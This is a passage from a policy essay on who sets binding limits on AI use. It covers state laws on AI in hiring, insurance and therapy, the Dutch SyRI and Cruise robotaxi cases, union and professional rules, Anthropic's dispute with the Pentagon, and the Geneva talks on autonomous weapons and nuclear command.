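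The duty to corroborate is stronger than the European rule on "solely" automated decisions, because a manager who just clicks to confirm has not corroborated the decision. But an employer can try to avoid the duty by arguing that the decision was based primarily on the manager's own opinion and only secondarily on the software. Workers will find this hard to disprove without the employer's records.

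The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, complaining of "overly broad definitions", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). State authorities will enforce it, and workers get no new right to sue.

The same unions supported AB 1883, which resembles the EU's rule on emotion recognition. It forbids workplace surveillance tools that use AI to infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, except for safety. Newsom's office also announced a law that stops lawyers from fully delegating core work, such as drafting briefs, to AI (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

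Health insurers use AI to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary and therefore whether to pay for it. Several states allow this but require a clinician to make or review any denial. California's SB 1120 has reserved the decision on medical necessity for physicians and other qualified professionals since January 2025. Georgia's SB 444, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, expressly lets AI take part in decisions, but an insurer may not issue a denial until a qualified person has reviewed the case with a clinician from a relevant field, whose judgment the AI cannot override. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) describes such rules as an emerging consensus among states, and notes that Georgia does not require insurers to tell patients or doctors that they used AI.

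Georgia's rule concentrates on denials, which makes sense because a wrongly refused scan may leave a patient without treatment, while a wrongly approved one costs the insurer some money. Suppose software handles 10,000 requests and proposes to deny 1,000, of which 100 deserve approval. Clinicians have to read only those 1,000, but if they catch half of the wrongful denials, 50 patients still lose care they should have had. The law's value depends almost entirely on the share of wrongful denials that clinicians catch, and patients who don't know that AI was involved may be less likely to appeal.

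### When judges stop a system

Courts usually decide whether a use of AI is legal rather than whether it is wise. In *Loomis* and the London face recognition case, the judges let the authorities keep using the systems, but in 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped a Dutch government system called SyRI (System Risk Indication).

SyRI was a system for detecting welfare and tax fraud. A city or agency could ask the social affairs ministry to combine government records on an area's residents, including their work, benefits, taxes, housing and debts. Software compared the records with a secret risk model and flagged people who seemed worth investigating. Officials then examined the flagged cases, so the software did not itself take away anyone's benefits.

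Civil liberties groups and the union federation FNV sued. On 5 February 2020 the judges ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They accepted that the government had good reason to fight fraud and could use new technology to do so. But it had refused to disclose the risk model and did not tell people that it had analysed their data, so neither the judges nor the residents could check whether the system was fair. The government had also used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, which increased the danger of discrimination against poor people and immigrants. The judges declared that the legislation had no binding effect, and the government did not appeal.

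The Wisconsin justices had accepted a secret method because Loomis could check his own information and dispute the score. The Dutch residents could do neither, since most never learned they had a score. Using human investigators did not make SyRI lawful, because the intrusion had already happened when the government combined the records, which makes the case more like face scanning than sentencing.

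Germany's Federal Constitutional Court limited a similar practice in February 2023. Police in the state of Hesse were using software from the American company Palantir to link their databases and look for connections between people, and Hamburg had passed a law allowing the same kind of analysis. The judges found that both states' laws permitted it in too wide a range of cases. They struck down the Hamburg provision at once, but gave Hesse until the end of September to write a narrower one and let its police continue under restrictions in the meantime. Hesse amended its law and kept the software.

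Both courts left the domain open to a better-designed system. The Dutch parliament could still allow AI to search for fraud by passing a law with more transparency and stronger safeguards. Judges can act only when somebody sues, which is difficult for people who do not know that a system has analysed them.

### Driverless taxis

Permits let a regulator reverse a decision without waiting for a lawsuit or a new law. In California, a company that wants to run driverless taxis needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to offer them to the public. To charge passengers, it also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, whose members the governor appoints.

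Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. The California Public Utilities Commission at first allowed these rides only at night, in part of the city, and at no more than 30 miles per hour. On 10 August 2023 the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. City officials had objected that the cars were getting in the way of fire engines, but they had no power to refuse permission.

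On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, and Waymo kept its permits. Cruise later admitted filing a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

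The Cruise case is good evidence for conditional entry as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators admitted a few driverless taxis in 2022 without having to predict whether they would be safe. They learned from those cars and removed Cruise's within weeks of the crash, while passengers could still use another company's. But the regulators had widened access less than two months before the crash, and they depended on Cruise for much of their information about it. The harm was also unusually easy to see. A permit system would work less well for a therapy chatbot that slowly made some users worse, because no single event would prompt a regulator to act.

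New York has been slower to allow driverless taxis. State law required a person in the driver's seat even during tests, so when New York City let Waymo test up to eight cars in August 2025, each needed a specialist behind the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul later proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature. If the cars are safer than human drivers, as Moor imagined, the delay means more road deaths. The delay does let New York study California's results before it decides.

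### Which decisions count as collective authority

Thirteen of these laws and permit systems are exercises of collective authority in the full sense. In each, elected lawmakers, or regulators using powers lawmakers gave them, made a binding decision on whether, or on what terms, AI may do a kind of work.

| Kind of decision | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | EU Article 5; therapy laws in Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island and Vermont; California's AB 1883 on emotions at work; New York's rule on driverless cars, as it stood in February 2026 | 7 |
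| Conditional entry | Utah's chatbot law; California's driverless-car permits | 2 |
| Human reviewer only | California's SB 1120, AB 1979 and SB 947; Georgia's SB 444 | 4 |

Several of the laws contain more than one kind of rule, so the table sorts each by its main effect. Colorado and Maine would add two bans if Ruder's count is right. The companion-chatbot laws would add a dozen cases of conditional entry, most not yet in force. Tennessee's law is binding, but it controls how companies describe a chatbot, not whether people may use one for therapy. SB 903 never became law.

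The Dutch and German judgments are harder to classify. They bound the governments that were using or planning to use the systems, and judges answer to the law, not to the software's buyer. But the judges were enforcing existing rights. They did not decide for the public whether looking for fraud or linking police files was worth the intrusion. The judgments are therefore a check on collective authority, one that can protect a minority from a careless majority.

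A decision can meet the definition and still leave out the people it affects most. California's commissioners answer, through the governor, to about 39 million people, while the taxis they approved in 2023 operated in a city of roughly 800,000 whose officials had objected. A city veto would have given those residents more control, but it could also have let any city along a route block a service the rest of the state wanted.

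## Limits set by unions, professions and AI companies

Unions have also limited where AI may operate by bargaining with employers, professions by writing rules for their members, and AI companies by setting conditions for their customers. Whether such a limit amounts to collective authority depends on who can change it and whether it binds the people who want to use AI.

### Hollywood writers

In September 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) ended a strike against the big studios with a new contract. Article 72 of the contract covers generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce new content. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the clauses.

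| Clause in Article 72 | Kind of limit |
|---|---|
| AI is not a "writer", and its text is not "literary material" | Definition |
| A studio must tell a writer if material it supplies came from AI | Disclosure |
| AI text does not reduce the writer's fee, credit or rights in the story | Price |
| A studio may not require a writer to use AI to write | Ban on compulsion |
| A writer may use AI only if the studio agrees | Consent, which the studio gives |
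| Both sides keep their legal claims about training AI on scripts | None |
| Studios meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss their use of AI | Information |

The clauses do not stop a studio from having AI write a screenplay and hiring a person to rewrite it, although the guild's summary said that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material". But they remove most of the reason to do so. Suppose the minimum fee is $100,000 for a screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. If the AI draft counted as a screenplay, the studio could pay only for a rewrite and save $60,000. Under Article 72, it must pay the full $100,000, plus a supplement for writers who start without any earlier material.

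These terms apply only to projects for which a producer hires a guild writer, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The studios promised not to publish AI text just to evade the pay rules, but Article 72 does not otherwise forbid a script that no person wrote.

The guild's 2026 contract runs until May 2030 and keeps all the AI protections from 2023, according to the WGA (2026). Under the contract text, also from the WGA, a studio must now notify the guild if it sells an outside company a licence to train a publicly available commercial AI system on writers' scripts, and must meet to discuss the licence if the guild asks. The guild cannot veto the sale, and the contract sets no fee. These requirements do not apply when a studio trains its own model.

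### Hollywood actors

The actors' contracts distinguish between two uses of AI. A *digital replica* imitates a particular actor, while a *synthetic performer* looks like a real person but is not identifiable as any particular person. The table compares SAG-AFTRA's contract, the *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), with the changes described in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

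| Use of AI | 2023 terms | 2026 changes | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica in the film that employs the actor | Consent to new material, and usually pay for the days the actor would have worked | Also covers replicas made without scanning the actor | Consent and price |
| Replica in another film | Separate consent and negotiation | – | Consent and price |
| Replica of an actor the film does not employ | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | At least the daily minimum, plus any residuals (payments for reuse) | Consent and price |
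| Altering a recorded performance | Consent, unless it stays substantially as scripted, performed or recorded | "Scripted" means a script the actor had by the last day of filming the scene | Consent |
| Dubbing into another language with a replica | No consent needed | Consent, for films that start shooting from July 2027 | Consent |
| Replica during a strike | – | Forbidden if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work | Ban |
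| Nude or sexual replica of a child | – | Forbidden | Ban |
| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice to the union, and bargaining over payment, "if any" | Only if it adds "significant additional value" | Conditional entry |
| Selling performances as training data | Regular meetings about payment, if any | Notice, and a meeting on request | Information |

Most of these clauses give an individual actor a choice. A well-known actor can refuse a replica and still find work, but an extra who refuses may lose the job to someone who agrees. Under the clause on synthetic performers, the union negotiates instead, because there is no actor to ask.

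Many people expected the union to demand that a studio using a synthetic performer pay a human's wages into a fund. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, this "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, was unacceptable to the studios, which said the use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The union settled for requiring a producer to show that a synthetic performer offers "significant" additional value over a human actor or a replica of one. Neither side defined "significant", so an arbitrator may have to.

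The union's national executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told TheWrap that negotiation and arbitration would take about a month, which the union expects to discourage producers. The 2023 contract limited remedies to money, so an arbitrator could not order a studio to remove a synthetic performer from a film. The 2026 terms increase the possible penalty by allowing the union to seek more than the studio would have paid a person.

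The union did get a fixed price for synthetic performers in advertising. Its 2025 commercials contract sets the price at one and a half session fees, plus pension and health contributions, when a synthetic performer appears alongside at least one human principal performer, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).

Martin Cid Magazine (2026) reported that members approved the 2026 film and television contract with 91.42% in favour on a turnout of 19.25%, so about 18% of eligible members voted for it. This is weak evidence of what most actors want, although the members who did not vote had the chance to, unlike audiences.

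### Dockworkers

American dockworkers have won firmer bans. The *Master Contract* between USMX, an alliance of port employers, and the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) runs from October 2024 to September 2030. It covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports on the East and Gulf Coasts, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. The contract's terms on automation apply whether or not a machine uses AI.

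The contract forbids fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment. It also forbids remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, even with a person at the controls. Both bans would apply even if the equipment had a perfect safety record. But "fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction", so a machine that does nearly all the work could still be allowed if a person does the rest.

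For most other new technology, an employer has to follow a procedure before buying anything:

1. The employer tells the union what the technology would do and how many people would work with it.
2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to negotiate. A trial of up to about 30 days may take place during this time.
3. If they fail to agree, a committee with three members from each side has 30 days to settle the matter.
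4. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the decision binds both sides.

The union has strong influence over staffing but no veto. The contract allows new yard cranes, which stack containers on land, to run remotely, but each needs at least one union operator while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. This requirement preserves both human control and a job.

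An employer that breaks the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, into a fund for the workers. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour. A busy terminal might be able to afford the payments but could not easily operate without dockworkers.

Union members approved the deal with nearly 99% of the vote, Supply Chain Dive reported. Importers and consumers had no vote, although they would bear some of the cost if the bans kept ports slow or expensive. The contract also applies only within its region. Several West Coast terminals are already fully automated or nearly so, according to an expert quoted in Day Pitney's *Experts Say Tentative Dockworkers Deal Strikes Balance*.

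### Professions and courts

A profession's power over AI usually comes from laws that reserve certain tasks, such as prescribing drugs or representing clients in court, for people with a licence. A board or court decides who qualifies, enforces rules of conduct and can revoke licences. Software cannot hold a licence, so these laws can keep AI from doing reserved work alone even if legislators never considered AI. The state laws on AI therapy build on this system.

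Professional conduct rules determine how much work a licensed person may delegate. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, allows lawyers to use generative AI but not to leave legal advice or negotiation to it alone, because those tasks require a lawyer's own judgment. The opinion is advisory, and state authorities decide whether to discipline a lawyer.

Professional bodies cannot discipline the companies that make AI. A state bar can punish a lawyer who submits a chatbot's invented cases to a court, but the chatbot's developer has no law licence to revoke. If people take their legal problems straight to the chatbot, authorities have to rely on other laws, such as those against practising law without a licence.

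Courts can also restrict AI in their own work. In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, issued a policy for the district courts it supervises. Judges and their staff may not "under any circumstances" use AI to reach findings, decide what relief to grant, or arrive at an order or judgment. They may use approved tools for limited purposes such as translation, but a qualified person must check the results. Courts must record each use, and anyone who breaks the policy may face discipline.

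Kerala's rule is much stricter than the one in *Loomis*, which let judges consult risk scores. The High Court reasoned that judges bear full responsibility for their judgments, and a more accurate AI system would not change that. But the rule is hard to enforce, because nobody else may know if a judge privately asks a chatbot how to decide a case and then writes the judgment unaided.

The policy is a domain decision, but not a clear case of collective authority. Like the Metropolitan Police's rules on face recognition, it governs an institution's own work. It is firmer than a personal promise because district judges cannot change it themselves, but the people whose cases they decide had no vote on it. It also does not cover the High Court judges who issued it.

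### How company usage policies work

An AI company's *usage policy* lists the purposes customers may not use its models for. The policy is part of the customer's contract, so the company can cut off anyone who breaks it. The company can also train its models to refuse forbidden requests, and it can monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Monitoring works less well if the customer runs the model on a private network the company cannot see.

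Company staff write these policies and can usually revise them without anyone else's approval. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept one on developing weapons. Companies' public-input exercises have not given outsiders a veto over such changes. A company can also negotiate different terms with a large customer, as Anthropic did with the US government.

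### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the events that followed.

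In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The label also stops defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. No US company had publicly received the label before, according to CGTN (2026).

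The Pentagon relied on two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company sued in two courts.

| | San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin | Washington, D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation, 26 March | Refused to pause the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, August | Designation upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |

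Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that officials had kept pursuing work with the company after the designation, which Lin thought inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

The appeals court majority thought the fear was reasonable. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not do work the department considered authorised. A developer can enforce its limits by changing the model, and this ability made Anthropic look like a risky supplier.

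The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. Neither court decided whether AI should control weapons or conduct mass surveillance.

### Who should decide what the military does with AI

The government argues that elected leaders command the armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to CGTN. Voters cannot replace Amodei as they can a president. A military that depends on a model also needs to know that its supplier will not forbid a lawful use during a war. The appeals court gave weight to a similar concern in April, when it balanced the financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of the military's AI supply during an active conflict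 (MeriTalk).

Anthropic argues that a supplier may refuse to take part in uses it considers dangerous. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose. That suggests the terms would have restricted it little at the time, although officials may not want to give up future options. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought another model. The supply-chain risk designation went further by restricting other companies' use of Claude. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports Anthropic's argument that the principle affects every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes.

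The government has the better argument about who should set military policy, and Anthropic has the better argument that a seller may decline a sale. But a contract allowing "all lawful uses" restricts the Pentagon only where the law does. Where Congress has set no limit, the Pentagon decides for itself how to use the system. Under either side's terms, the public would therefore depend on the restraint of one party to the contract. An act of Congress on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance would be an exercise of collective authority and would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, whereas Anthropic's refusal applies only to Claude.

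### Whom these bodies answer to

| | Answers to | Can enforce its limits by | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Members, who vote on the contract | Arbitration, damages and strikes | Customers, workers outside the union and employers outside the contract |
| Profession or court system | Licensing boards or senior judges, within powers set by law | Discipline or loss of a licence | Clients and litigants, who have little say, and companies that sell AI directly to the public |
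| AI company | Its directors and owners | Contract terms, refusals by the model and loss of access | People affected by the model who are neither customers nor owners |

Union contracts come closest to collective authority. The studios and port employers want to use the technology, but they cannot change the terms alone before 2030. A licensing board has similar power over its members if the law backs its rules. An AI company's usage policy is far from collective authority because the company can revise it alone.

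A union can set only the limits that its members and their employers agree to in bargaining. The dockworkers won a 62% pay rise and bans on automation in the same contract, and they could give up some of those bans for more money in the next negotiations. That might be a fair bargain for them, but a port's customers or a film's audience have no part in such negotiations.

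## Limits on AI in weapons and nuclear command

An act of Congress could bind the Pentagon, but not the armed forces of other countries. Governments have therefore spent more than a decade discussing international limits on *autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. An example is a drone that searches an area, recognises a tank and strikes it.

Both kinds of control come up in these talks. Many governments want *meaningful human control* over each use of force, which is decision oversight. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) explains that for control to be meaningful, the person formally "in the loop" must also understand what the system is doing, monitor it in real time, be able to step in, and answer for the outcome. A ban on machines that select people as targets would instead close a domain to AI, however accurate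 the machines became.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has recommended both banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably and restricting where, when and against which targets armies may use the rest. A warship's gun could still shoot down incoming missiles automatically, but a drone could not hunt for soldiers on its own. During the November 2026 talks, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control.

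Armies want autonomous drones partly because they can keep operating when an enemy jams the radio link between drone and pilot. A drone that needs approval for each strike is useless without that link.

### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is a framework, and each of its five protocols sets rules for one category of weapon (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

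The convention has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. If each government independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all 128 would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Governments influence one another, so this only illustrates how a proposal with overwhelming support can fail.

The parties have agreed on a ban by consensus before. In October 1995 they adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It took effect in 1998, before any army had used such weapons widely, and more than 100 states have joined it. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons cite it as proof that governments can ban a kind of weapon before it spreads.

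The protocol on blinding lasers is an encouraging but limited precedent for autonomous weapons. Armies gave up little, because the protocol lets them keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, and it does not cover blinding as a side effect of a laser's legitimate military use. A laser built to blind is also a distinct object, whereas autonomy is usually software that an army can add to a drone it already owns. Autonomous weapons were also "already in use", Brazil's delegate told the 2026 conference, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian.

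The parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a formal group of experts. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, drafted a text and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries said this draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did. The experts agreed on a set of elements that month, but only after heavily weakening the text.

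### The Seventh Review Conference

In November 2026 the parties met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador proposed finishing a draft by 2028, and 163 countries had recently voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). By the middle of the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

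Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The proposal weakened over the week. The table follows the account in Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

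| Time | What the draft asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or possibly just "consider and formulate", a protocol or some other instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
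| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference adopted the last version. The experts have until 2028 to agree on a text, and nobody has settled whether it will have legal force. Even if they agree, the parties would have to decide by consensus to adopt the text as a protocol, which would bind only the states that joined it.

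The Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The experts must now write an instrument rather than a list of its possible parts, which is some progress. But the most important choice, whether states will be bound, is as open as it was in 2023.

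### Why some states oppose a binding treaty

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling, while American delegates looked for a statement everyone could accept. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to any negotiations. The United States prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

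The Guardian also listed South Korea, Japan, Turkey, the UK, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. The positions of France and Germany are unclear, since in October both had joined a call by 50 states for a strict mandate to negotiate.

Some opponents of a ban argued that existing law is sufficient. Humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, so an army that uses a drone unable to make this distinction breaks the law. A ban might also forbid a machine that distinguishes soldiers from civilians better than a frightened young soldier does.

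This is a good answer to people who worry mainly about mistakes, but it does not answer those who think a machine should never choose which person to kill. The existing rules do not clearly forbid a machine from making that choice if the attack is otherwise lawful, and they leave each army to judge how much human control is enough. A 2023 Pentagon directive, for example, called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which commanders can interpret more loosely than "meaningful human control".

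Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere and adopt a text by majority vote. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. But the countries with the most advanced weapons could decline to join, and the treaty would then not bind them.

### Nuclear command

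Governments agree more readily that AI should not decide to launch nuclear weapons. Eriksson and colleagues' survey suggests that the American public agrees. In 2022 the United States, the UK and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other nuclear-armed states (Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) joined neither statement.

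The following month, Congress included a related statement of policy, Section 1638, in its annual defence law. It states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". It carries no penalty. A stricter bill from 2023 would have barred spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

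The three-country pledge covers more than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi because it includes the information that leads to a decision. If an AI system warns that missiles are approaching and a president has ten minutes to respond, a human still makes the decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but may have little to go on except the warning. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. He doubted it because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles and because ground radar had not confirmed any. If the same AI system interpreted both the satellite and radar data, the radar would no longer give an officer an independent check.

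In November 2026 President Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding at a meeting in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes it more narrowly, as an agreement about major strikes, and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. A human could be "involved" in anything from choosing a target to pressing a button. That same week, American delegates in Geneva resisted binding rules on human control.

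### What is binding and what others can verify

| Limit | Is it binding? | Can other countries verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Yes, on states that have joined | There are no routine inspections, but the weapons and injuries are physical evidence |
| US, UK and French nuclear pledge, 2022 | No | No |
| Biden–Xi nuclear statement, 2024 | No | No |
| US defence law, 2024 | It is law, but only as a statement of policy | No, though Congress can question officials |
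| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | No public sign that it is | No |
| Geneva mandate, 2026 | It commits the parties to more talks, not to any limit on weapons | Not applicable |

Human control is hard to verify because it leaves little physical trace. Two drones could be physically identical, with one programmed to wait for approval and the other to fire without it. An inspector would have to read the software, and the owner could change it after the inspector left. Records of who approved each strike would be better evidence, but armies have good reasons to keep them secret and could falsify them.

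A promise that nobody can verify may still have some effect. Officers trained to expect a human decision may object if a government removes it, and neither the United States nor China gains much from letting software start a nuclear war. The incentive to keep such a promise is weaker for battlefield drones, because an army that breaks it might win a battle.

### Reviewing targets in the war on Iran

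The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a severe test of case-by-case review. American forces used Maven, a system that began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The current version, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, video and other intelligence to help staff find targets. A person decides whether to attack, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover Maven.

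Newsweek reported in November 2026, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers could have spent longer than that on each target, because many people work at once. If *N* teams each review one target at a time, around the clock, the average time available per target is *N* times the average gap between strikes.

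| Teams on duty | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per decision at 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 500 | 12 hours | 30 minutes |

The US military is aiming for the faster rate, according to media investigations that the Guardian cited. The number of teams that reviewed targets in Iran is not public. Planners may also have spent months on some targets before the war, which would allow more careful study but give the information time to become outdated. An army might use AI to reduce its staff as well as to find more targets. In 2024 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people in an American army corps, using Maven, had matched the targeting performance of a unit of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

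An American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that the company did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

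It is therefore too early to say that AI caused the deaths. People have made similar mistakes without it. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the United States blamed faulty targeting that relied on outdated maps. But if the press accounts of Minab are right, human approval failed in a familiar way. A reviewer who checks a proposed target against the same outdated records will find that it matches. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many wrong scores because they had another source of information. In Minab, the reported warnings could have served that purpose if someone with the power to stop the strike had acted on them.

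Better review would also leave open how many strikes AI should make possible. Suppose an army without AI attacks 100 targets a day and 2% are mistakes, so it makes two wrongful strikes. If AI lets it attack 1,000 targets a day with an error rate of 1%, it makes ten wrongful strikes, even though each decision is more reliable. The extra attacks might shorten the war and save lives overall, or they might mainly destroy targets that commanders would once have considered too minor to attack. An officer who approves targets one at a time can't determine which is happening.

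### How far public opposition extends

Jungherr and colleagues tested whether people who object to lethal autonomous weapons also object to other military AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate six uses were, from 1 to 7.

| | AI supports a decision | A person stays in the loop | AI acts alone |
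|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-lethal** | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Recommending evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| **Lethal** | Identifying targets for future air strikes | Suggesting attacks during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units |

In every country, people were less supportive of the lethal uses, and least supportive of the system that destroys enemy units by itself. Even so, that system's average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the UK, at 3.89.

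The researchers separately measured moral opposition to lethal autonomy by asking, for example, whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. They then estimated how strongly this opposition predicted support for each use, taking into account people's other attitudes. Zero means no association, and a negative number means people with stronger moral objections were less supportive.

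| Uses of military AI | Association with moral opposition |
|---|---|
| All six | −0.02 |
| The three non-lethal uses | +0.04 |
| The three lethal uses | −0.08 |
| The fully autonomous lethal system alone | −0.17 |

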